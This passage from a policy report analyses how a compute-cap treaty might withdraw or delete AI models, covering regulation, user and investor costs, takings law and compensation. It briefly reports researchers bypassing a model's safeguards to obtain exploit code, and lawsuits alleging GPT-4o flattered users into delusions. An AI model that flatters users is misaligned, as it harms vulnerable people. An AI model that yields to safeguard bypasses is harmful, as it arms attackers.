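If inspectors counted this as one run, it would be nearly twice what MIRI's draft allows. Under the Commission's interpretation, V3.1 is the same model as V3, which came out in December 2024, so it would share V3's 2027 deadline. Developers therefore have some reason to keep improving an old base model, but only until that deadline.

The Commission applies a different test when another company modifies the model. That company becomes responsible for a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Its duties cover only the modification unless the original model posed systemic risk, in which case the company takes on all the duties for that class.

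Companies that modified models before August 2025 may also have extra time to comply. *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, suggests that Article 111 would ease their uncertainty if both the original and the modified version were on the market before then.

SB 53 gives no figure for a substantial modification, but large developers have to explain in their published plans how they decide what counts as one. California's earlier Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the governor vetoed in 2024, did set a figure. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have become a separate covered model, while one fine-tuned with less would have counted as a derivative of the original.

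The table applies these rules to Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

| Rule | Further training that crosses the line | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²³ FLOP | 0.02% |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6% |
| EU, if another company does the training | about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 33% |
| EU, if xAI does the training | No limit | No limit |
| SB 53 | No set amount | No set amount |

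Crossing a compute threshold in the EU or California means more paperwork and testing, so legislators had little reason to set it low, whereas crossing MIRI's would breach the treaty. If a compute cap used the EU's definitions, the owner of an old model could keep training it without limit.

The EU's method of counting computation would also do little to restrict distillation. A developer that trains a student model on text generated by its own older model must count the computation used to generate that text, including any text it discarded, unless the text is publicly accessible. It need not count the computation used to train the older model. A student of Grok 4 could therefore fall well below the threshold, which it could not do under a causal-history rule.

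### China's rules on public services

China gave existing services no general exemption. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of when the provider trained the model. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with regulators. Companies may develop models and use them internally without following these rules.

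Shortly before the measures took effect, Apple reportedly removed more than 100 apps offering ChatGPT-like services from its Chinese store because they lacked the necessary permits. Baidu had been testing its chatbot, Ernie Bot, with a limited group since March, and opened it to everyone on 31 August after getting approval. In both cases, availability depended on permission to serve the public, and the measures set no limit on training computation.

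China also softened its position on retraining. A draft from April 2023 gave providers three months to retrain a model to stop it generating prohibited content again. The final measures still list retraining as one way to correct a model, but they drop that deadline. Providers must update their filing when the filed details change, so regulators can follow a service through successive versions without deciding how much additional training makes a new model.

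### The American rule on exporting weights

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Because it applied to exports, the rule would have covered weights that a developer already had.

The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones. A treaty could use the same baseline to decide which closed models to withdraw.

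The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies were due to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Even if the rule had stayed in place, companies could have kept running their models in the United States.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to destroy models. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, misled users about its use of facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, the company agreed to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

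In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a complaint that its app for children had collected personal data without their parents' permission. It paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2023 Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. The FTC said its system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell outside firms to do the same.

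These settlements show that an American regulator can make deletion part of a remedy, but they are weak precedents for deleting models above a compute cap. The FTC accused the companies of breaking the law when they collected or used the data, while developers trained the above-cap models legally. The companies could also train replacements on data they were allowed to use, whereas a cap would prevent developers from training replacements above it. All three companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed deletion without their consent. The Everalbum order relied on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted the material, and such a statement would not satisfy a rival government.

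Copyright law could lead to deletion too. American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, *The New York Times* asked for the destruction of models that incorporated its articles. A court's power to order this could depend partly on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works used in training.

In November 2025, two European courts reached different conclusions about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on, though they applied different laws to different models. The High Court in London found that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs because the weights did not store the photographs. A week later, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and that this counted as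 reproducing them. It ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement and refused the company's request for six months to comply, but did not order it to delete its models.

In a separate American case, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books, but not that it could build a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but it kept the models.

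A compute cap would make orders like Munich's harder to obey. A developer that had to remove copied text from an old model could not retrain it from scratch without that text if the new run exceeded the cap. It would have to filter the model's answers, use whatever further training the cap allowed to remove the text, or withdraw the model.

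## What withdrawal would cost users, firms and economies

When a government withdraws a model, users can switch to the best model that is still legal, so they lose only the difference in value between the two, plus the cost of switching.

Suppose a software company gets $10 million a year in value, after fees, from a model that is then withdrawn under a treaty. The best permitted model would give it $7 million a year, and the company would spend $2 million in the first year on rewriting its prompts, testing the results and retraining staff. If permitted models didn't improve, it would lose $5 million in the first year and $3 million in each later year.

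### How long the loss would last

Permitted models would normally catch up as algorithms improved. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a new model within the cap matches the old one after

years = ln(C ÷ K) ÷ ln(r)

where C is the computation used to train the old model and K is the cap. For a model trained with as much computation as Grok 4, C ÷ K is 500 under MIRI's cap. The table shows what the software company would lose over ten years if such a model were brand new when the cap began, and if the $3 million gap then shrank steadily to zero.

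| Algorithmic progress | Time to match the old model | Company's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 3.5 years | $7.2 million |
| Threefold a year | 5.7 years | $10.5 million |
| None | Never | $32 million |

The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research to get as close as possible to the last row. This restriction would make their cap effective, but it would also make withdrawal most expensive, which gives them another reason to let old models keep running.

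The catch-up time starts when a developer trains the old model, so part of it will have passed by the time a government withdraws the model. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so if a cap took effect in January 2027, the remaining wait would be about 4.2 years at the threefold rate and 2 years at the sixfold rate.

The loss also depends on where governments set the cap. GPT-4 is above a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, but DeepSeek-V3 is a better model and is below it. GPT-4's remaining users would therefore lose little beyond the time and money spent switching. Kimi K3.1 Pro may also be below that cap, and it is only about three months behind the best closed models. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, governments would also have to withdraw DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best legal replacement would be much weaker.

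Switching costs vary too much for any formula to capture. The chief executive of the technology company Mill told Axios (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026) that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential" and growing, which suggests that many could switch easily. Switching would be harder for a hospital that had to validate a new model before using it with patients.

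The loss would be greatest if no model could run at all. *The Closing Window* warns that governments that did not trust chip monitoring might power the chips off as a last resort. The software company would then lose the full $10 million a year.

### What depends on existing models

Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, up $10 billion from a month earlier, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). It had 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 a year, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to an unnamed source quoted in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At those rates, the two companies together were taking in about $11 billion a month.

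AI companies' lost revenue is a poor measure of what society would lose. The companies would save some expenses, such as part of the nearly $9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. Customers would also spend some of the money on permitted models instead. But revenue leaves out the value users get beyond the price they pay, which is large for a service that many people use free. OpenAI said in February 2026 that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week.

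The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated how much users gain from generative AI in a 2025 article in *The Wall Street Journal*. They offered Americans money to give it up for a month and found that users wanted $98 on average, or about $97 billion nationwide for 2024. This figure measures the loss of every generative model, so it overstates the cost of withdrawing only some of them. If the models still permitted preserved 80% of the benefit, the loss would be about $19 billion a year. But people use AI much more now than in 2024, so the total benefit is probably higher.

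Businesses depend on AI to very different degrees. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Its definition of AI includes older techniques, such as image recognition, that often use small models well below any proposed cap.

Productivity studies find clear gains on particular tasks but smaller effects on whole businesses. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that customer service agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) covered 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the study found no significant effect on their earnings or recorded hours. Both studies covered much weaker models than today's.

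Anthropic employees also reported productivity gains far larger than the speed-up METR measured in the company's progress. A company that withdrew AI from its staff would lose the extra output, which may be much smaller than the increase in activity.

Italy provides some evidence of what happens when people suddenly lose a model. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks in 2023 after the data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. It also found that more Italians began using tools to bypass internet blocks. With a larger sample, the same researchers later found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and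 better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The direction of the effect therefore seems uncertain, and programmers rely on AI far more now than they did in 2023.

### Shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including stock options, and the shares closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At the offer price, Amazon's stake was worth about $159 billion and Google parent Alphabet's about $149 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). If a withdrawal order pushed the shares a quarter below the offer price, Amazon's stake would be worth about $40 billion less than at the offer price, and Alphabet's about $37 billion less.

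Many smaller investors would lose money too, including some who never chose to buy the shares. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds, which pension savers often hold, will buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year.

A fall in the share price mostly reflects lower expected profits, so adding it to lost profits would count the same loss twice. Some of the fall would also be a transfer to companies with permitted models, which would gain customers. Investors also had some warning. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus described the June export controls on its models and said similar government action could happen again.

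The wider financial effects are harder to predict. By the time Anthropic listed, the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October, partly because investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off. The smaller models still permitted would need fewer chips to serve the same customers, so a broad withdrawal could also reduce the value of data centres and the debt that paid for them.

### OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o

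OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. The company was trying to simplify the service by having software choose a model for each request. Many users complained that GPT-5 seemed colder or that the change had disrupted their work. Within about a day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within days.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, and that it had used the earlier complaints to improve the tone of its newer models. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and fewer daily users, so 0.1% would be fewer than 900,000 people. But only subscribers could choose GPT-4o, so the share among subscribers was higher.

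GPT-5 did better on most tests, so a comparison of scores would have shown no loss. Some users lost something the tests didn't measure, such as a conversational style they liked or, for a few, what felt like a companion. OpenAI said people had also needed time to move creative work to newer models. The six extra months probably made the final retirement easier, although most users had moved because GPT-5 was the default.

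Some of what users valued may have been bad for them. In November 2025, OpenAI faced seven lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides or delusions, partly by flattering users and agreeing with them. Surveys of how much people would pay to keep a model would count even a harmful attachment as a benefit.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 is closer to what a treaty might require, because it followed a government order. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 along with Mythos 5, its restricted counterpart. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

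According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tried could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argued that such a narrow finding should not lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

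Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, so they lost only the difference between those and Fable. Fable's output cost $50 per million tokens, twice as much as Opus's, so people who chose it presumably thought the improvement was worth the extra money. They had access to it for only three days, which left little time to build it into their work. Some Mythos users probably lost more, because they relied on it to find flaws in their own software.

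The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day with a new filter. The filter blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and those went to Opus 4.8 instead. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that BridgeMind, a group that tests models, measured a drop in Fable's debugging score from 86.2 to 25.9, though nobody had independently verified the result.

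Anthropic also rationed the model after its return. Subscribers could spend at most half their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July, and would then have to buy credits. After complaints, Anthropic extended their access until 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). Limited computing capacity explains at least part of this rationing, so the suspension does not account for all of users' later frustration.

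The suspension did no obvious damage to Anthropic's growth. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% higher than in the second quarter, which included the suspension, but we don't know how much Anthropic would have earned without it. In FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the median forecast for Anthropic's annual revenue rate in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion after the order. However, the low end of the forecast range for its market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the controls ended. These are one company's forecasts, but they are consistent with customers having good substitutes and investors worrying about another order.

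That worry could affect other developers and their customers. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that sudden orders could have a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model. A treaty that announced its criteria and dates in advance would cause less uncertainty.

The withdrawals of GPT-4o and Fable 5 are poor guides to the cost of a strict cap, because users could switch to another leading model from the same company. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would remove all the leading models at once. The loss would be smaller if open models were exempt or people ignored the ban on them.

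### What deletion would add

Both companies could restore their models quickly because they had kept the weights. If they had deleted the weights, they could not have done this, and customers who had paid to fine-tune the models would have lost their versions too.

Deleting a model therefore costs more than withdrawing it, because deletion removes the chance to use it again. Suppose there is a 25% chance that after two years governments decide the software company's old model is safe to use. At the threefold rate of progress, the model's remaining advantage would be worth $3.6 million to the company. Switching back would cost another $2 million, leaving a gain of $1.6 million. Deletion would remove the 25% chance of that gain, so its expected cost would be $0.4 million higher than that of withdrawal.

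At the sixfold rate, the remaining advantage would be worth less than $1 million, so the company wouldn't switch back and would lose nothing from deletion. With no algorithmic progress, the old model would be worth $24 million over the last eight of the ten years, and the chance to resume using it would be worth $5.5 million.

A government would have to weigh the value of that chance against the risks of theft and cheating that come with keeping the weights.

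## Compensation claims by developers and investors

A developer that loses a model to a withdrawal or deletion order may ask the government for compensation. In the United States, it would rely on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The government usually owes nothing for regulating how owners use their property, so the developer would have to show that the order went further than regulation.

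AI companies have already begun to make such claims. In December 2025 xAI sued to stop a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law would take its trade secrets. Musser (2026) reports in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that a federal court refused in March to block the law, because xAI had not shown that such general summaries threatened any secret. The case is on appeal.

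### Regulating property and taking it

A government's best precedent for denying compensation is *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). Peter Mugler had built a brewery before Kansas banned the manufacture of beer. The property was worth $10,000 as a brewery and at most $2,500 for any other purpose. The Supreme Court held that Mugler was owed no compensation because a state does not take property when it forbids a use that it considers harmful to public health or safety.

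Courts now decide whether most regulations require compensation by using a test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), a case that arose after the city stopped Penn Central, the owner of Grand Central Terminal, from building an office tower on top of it. Judges consider how much value the owner loses, how much the rule upsets the expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. Penn Central lost, partly because it could keep using the station as before.

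If the government physically takes property, however, it normally has to pay even if the owner's loss is small. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), officials ordered raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices stable. The Court called this a taking, but accepted that a limit on production might have cost the growers just as much without being a taking. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the government must also pay if a regulation removes all economic use of a piece of land.

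Weights are information, so a developer would first have to show that they count as property. Musser explains that copyright probably doesn't protect them, because a mathematical process produces them, but that trade secret law can. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data on its pesticides, and the agency could use that data to assess competitors' products. Monsanto could claim compensation only for data it had submitted while the law promised secrecy.

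The Court also thought that a company in an industry of long-standing public concern should expect regulation. AI developers have publicly warned of the dangers of their technology and the risk of government action, so they would struggle to argue that they expected to sell every model indefinitely. A developer whose weights are already public could not claim them as a trade secret.

### The bump-stock cases

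The closest American parallel to a deletion order is a 2018 rule on bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill 58 people in Las Vegas, the government gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them and offered no payment.

The owners lost at first in a 2021 federal appeals court decision, *McCutchen v. United States* (FindLaw). Congress had banned new machine guns in 1986, before these bump stocks existed, so the judges reasoned that the owners had never had a right to keep anything that a valid interpretation of the ban covered. They left open whether an order to destroy goods is a physical taking and whether a safety purpose excuses the government from paying. A concurring judge would have ruled for the government on safety grounds (Fed Circuit Blog, 2021).

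In 2024 the Supreme Court decided that bump stocks are not machine guns, which removed the basis for the McCutchen ruling, and other owners revived a lawsuit that the courts had dismissed. The manufacturer Slide Fire later joined their case. It says it destroyed more than 85,000 bump stocks worth $350 to $1,200 each, or between $30 million and $102 million in total. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (Smith, 2026), a Court of Federal Claims judge let Slide Fire's claim proceed, finding it plausible that the order was a physical taking even though the company destroyed the bump stocks itself. He also let Slide Fire claim for its patents, which the ban had made useless. The company still has to prove its case.

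The reasoning in McCutchen would not help a government that withdrew today's models, because no earlier law banned them. It might help with later models if Congress passed a law now stating that it may order the withdrawal of any model trained from then on above a certain amount of computation. Developers would then train such models knowing the risk, although the Supreme Court held in 2001, in a case about land, that advance notice does not automatically defeat a claim.

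### Which treatment of weights is most exposed

The table compares the treatments under American law. No court has yet decided a case about model weights, so the last column is a judgement based on the precedents.

| Treatment | Closest precedents | Risk of having to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on public service only | *Mugler*, *Penn Central* | Low |
| Ban on all use | *Penn Central*, *Lucas* | Moderate |
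| Forced deletion | Bump-stock cases | High, but unsettled |
| Seizure into sealed custody | *Horne* | High |
| Seizure, with the state or its approved users running the model | *Horne*, *Monsanto* | Highest |

A use ban is the safest option for the government. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, including those dealers had acquired legally before the ban. The Court found no taking because the dealers could keep the objects. A developer that must stop selling a model but may keep the weights is in a similar position.

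A ban on all use is riskier because weights are worth little to a company that can't run them. The developer might argue that its model had lost all its value, as the land had in *Lucas*. But the Court suggested in that case that owners of goods, unlike owners of land, should expect that a new rule might make their property worthless. It has also said that a loss of 95% is not a total loss, so if a $10 billion model was still worth $500 million because it might be used again later, the developer would have to rely on the less favourable *Penn Central* test. A government could strengthen its position by setting a date to review the ban.

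Custody changes the analysis because someone other than the owner gets the weights. If officials took the only copies, this would resemble *Horne*. If they took one copy and left the developer another, the developer would still lose control over who could use the secret. The claim would be strongest if the government then ran the model for its own cyberdefence, because it would itself be using private property for a public purpose. Sealing the weights on the developer's own premises would look more like a use ban.

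The government would have some good arguments in a deletion case. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order cedar trees cut down, without paying for their value, because they carried a disease that harms apple trees. Musser adds that the government need not always pay for property it takes in an emergency, but an order that follows months of treaty negotiations would hardly be an emergency. The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, notes that the Supreme Court cases cited to defend the bump-stock rule all concerned state laws, so it's less clear how far they protect the federal government.

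A developer that won its claim would not recover all its losses. Courts generally compensate owners for the market value of their property, but not for harm to their business. Smith cites a 1925 case in which the government paid a family for farmland it had taken for a weapons testing ground, but not for the loss of their corn-canning business. Customers who had built products on a deleted model would have an even weaker claim, since the government would not have taken anything they owned.

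Shareholders usually can't claim compensation for a fall in the share price either, but they could if the government took their shares. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that Sanders's proposal to take half the stock of major AI companies would plainly require compensation, and recommends restricting dangerous uses of AI instead.

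### Germany's nuclear exit

Germany phased out nuclear power after companies had used it legally for decades, and eventually paid them about €2.4 billion. A 2002 law limited how much more electricity each plant could produce, and owners could transfer these allowances between plants. In late 2010 the government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it reversed the extension and set fixed closing dates, the last at the end of 2022.

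Energy companies sued over Germany's nuclear exit. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the exit and ruled that it was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired the companies' property. But the court found that the law burdened the companies unfairly in two respects. RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce all the electricity they had been promised in 2002, and some companies had invested in their plants between October 2010 and March 2011 because the government had just extended the plants' lives. The court did not require payment for the profits the cancelled extension would have brought.

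Sweden's state-owned Vattenfall also brought an international arbitration claim under the Energy Charter Treaty in 2012, seeking about €4.7 billion. In 2021 the companies accepted a settlement and dropped their cases. Vattenfall got €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million.

German law would therefore treat deletion differently from the recent American ruling on bump stocks. An order to delete a developer's weights would probably not be an expropriation if the state acquired nothing, though the developer might still be owed compensation if the burden were excessive. Seizing the weights for a state custodian would be closer to expropriation.

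The German case also shows how an exemption can create a claim. Suppose a government promised that existing models could run until 2032, and a developer spent $500 million adapting one for hospitals. If the government then banned the model in 2029, the developer could claim compensation, arguing that it had relied on the promise. A government could reserve the right, in the exemption itself, to end it early without paying compensation.

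### Claims under investment treaties

Thousands of treaties let foreign investors take a government to international arbitration, usually without suing in its courts first. Most require compensation for expropriation, including indirect expropriation, in which the investor keeps the property but loses most of its value. A Singaporean shareholder in an American AI company, for example, might bring a claim under the free trade agreement between the United States and Singapore. The United States and China have no such treaty with each other.

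Arbitrators have often accepted that governments need not pay compensation for genuine public-health measures. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*, the tobacco company challenged rules that required health warnings to cover 80% of each cigarette packet and allowed only one version of each brand, which forced it to stop selling seven of its 13 products. In 2016 the tribunal rejected its claims, finding that Uruguay had acted in good faith, without discrimination and in proportion to the danger. It ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs.

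A ban on some uses of a model would be easy to defend on these grounds, but an order to delete the model would be harder to defend, because Philip Morris kept a profitable business in Uruguay and tribunals are less forgiving when a state takes property outright. In *Santa Elena v. Costa Rica* (2000), a tribunal awarded $16 million for land that Costa Rica took for a national park, and held that the environmental purpose did not reduce the compensation owed. A government would also weaken its defence if it withdrew foreign models while sparing equally dangerous domestic ones.

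Even weak claims can delay a policy. New Zealand put off its law on plain cigarette packets while Philip Morris pursued a claim against Australia over a similar law. The company lost that case in 2015. A small country might likewise hesitate to order a foreign developer to withdraw a model if the developer could afford years of litigation.

### Paying for surrender

Governments sometimes pay owners to give up property without a court order. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996, Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and bought them from their owners. Australia's constitution requires the federal government to pay on just terms for property it acquires. Owners handed in more than 640,000 guns and received about A$300 million, or roughly A$470 per gun. The government funded the programme by temporarily raising the income tax levy for health care from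 1.5% to 1.7%.

Buying weights would work less well, since a developer could secretly keep a copy. Governments could reduce this risk by spreading the payments over ten years and stopping them if a copy appeared. Copies of an open-weight model would not be worth buying, because anyone could download another to sell.

Chips would be a better purchase, but an expensive one. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million leading AI chips. If each cost about $31,000, the price of an H100 in 2025, buying them all would cost roughly $630 billion. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might use its power to take property, with compensation, to bring chips into monitored sites. Their draft limits the cost by leaving the chips in private ownership and letting companies keep using them.

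Germany made closing coal plants cheaper by having their owners compete for compensation. Owners offered to close a plant for a stated price, and the government accepted the lowest bids relative to the emissions saved. The first auction, in 2020, closed about 4.8 gigawatts of capacity for €317 million. The maximum price fell in later rounds, and owners who waited too long risked an order to close without payment. Governments could run a similar auction for old models, but the bidding might not be very competitive because there are only a few major developers.

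### Whether governments should pay

The main objection to compensation is that it rewards the people who created the danger. A developer that trained a risky model would get its money back from taxpayers, while a cautious competitor that never trained one would get nothing. Market value also leaves out the harm a model might do to others. A model could be worth $10 billion to its owner because the owner would not have to pay for most of the damage it might cause.

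Payment has the same effect as an exemption on a developer's willingness to take risks, which is why Kaplow opposed both. It could also bring back the rush to train before a cap. In the earlier example, it was not worth spending $1 billion to hurry a $10 billion model that had only a 5% chance of escaping deletion. If the government refunded the $1 billion whenever it deleted the model, the expected return would be

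0.05 × $10 billion + 0.95 × $1 billion = $1.45 billion

and hurrying would be profitable. Compensation at full market value would make it almost as attractive as a guaranteed exemption.

The case for compensation is mostly practical. Developers that expect a fair price have less reason to fight the order in court, hide copies or lobby for an exemption. Without compensation, a government may also leave a dangerous model in use for fear of being sued. Smith writes that Congress exempted existing machine guns in 1986 partly to avoid a large compensation bill. A government that has to pay for each withdrawal also has a reason to withdraw only models dangerous enough to justify the cost.

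These arguments support limited payments better than full ones. Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market, several hundred times the German nuclear settlement. Its weights are only part of that value, but paying the full market price for every leading model could still make withdrawal unaffordable. Reimbursing developers for money they spent because of a government promise would cost far less and would not reward anyone who trained a model after learning of the cap.

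### What a treaty could provide

Countries that adopt a compute cap could agree that withdrawing a model under the cap does not breach their investment treaties. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement signed in 2016, lets its members bar investors from challenging tobacco controls in arbitration. A similar clause in an AI treaty would bind only that treaty's members, so investors from other countries could still bring claims under older agreements.

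Such a clause could not remove the right to compensation under the US Constitution, because the Supreme Court has held that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights. But it could send claims to a special tribunal. In 1981 the United States and Iran ended many lawsuits in American courts, moved the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague, and set aside $1 billion from Iran to pay awards. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement but left companies free to argue later that the arrangement had taken their property.

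The laws that implement the treaty should include a way to claim compensation, even if their drafters expect to owe nothing. With a claims process in place, a court would be more likely to make the government pay than to block the withdrawal. Musser contrasts *Monsanto*, in which the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent companies to arbitration first, with *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts cigarette-ingredient disclosure law that provided no compensation.

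A treaty could also set a standard payment, such as a developer's unrecovered training cost. If a model cost $1 billion to train and had earned $700 million after running costs, its owner would receive $300 million. Owners would receive nothing for models trained after a retroactive cut-off date, so developers could not gain compensation by rushing to train models before the cap took effect. American courts could still award more if they found a taking, so the government might offer the standard payment quickly in return for a promise not to sue.

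Members would then have to decide how to divide the cost of compensation. If each government paid its own developers, the United States would probably pay the most, which would give it another reason to prefer an exemption. Members could instead use a common fund. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, richer countries pay into a fund that covers poorer countries' additional costs of switching to safer chemicals, but not all of their companies' lost profits.

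The draft by Scher and colleagues funds the agreement's regular budget through contributions from Executive Council members, at first only the United States and China, but has no provision for compensating developers. If a wider group shared the cost of compensation according to the United Nations' regular budget scale, the United States would pay 22% and China about 20%. The other members would pay about $5.8 billion of a $10 billion bill, much of it to American shareholders. They might reasonably ask the companies that still had permitted models to pay instead, since those companies would gain many of the affected developers' customers.
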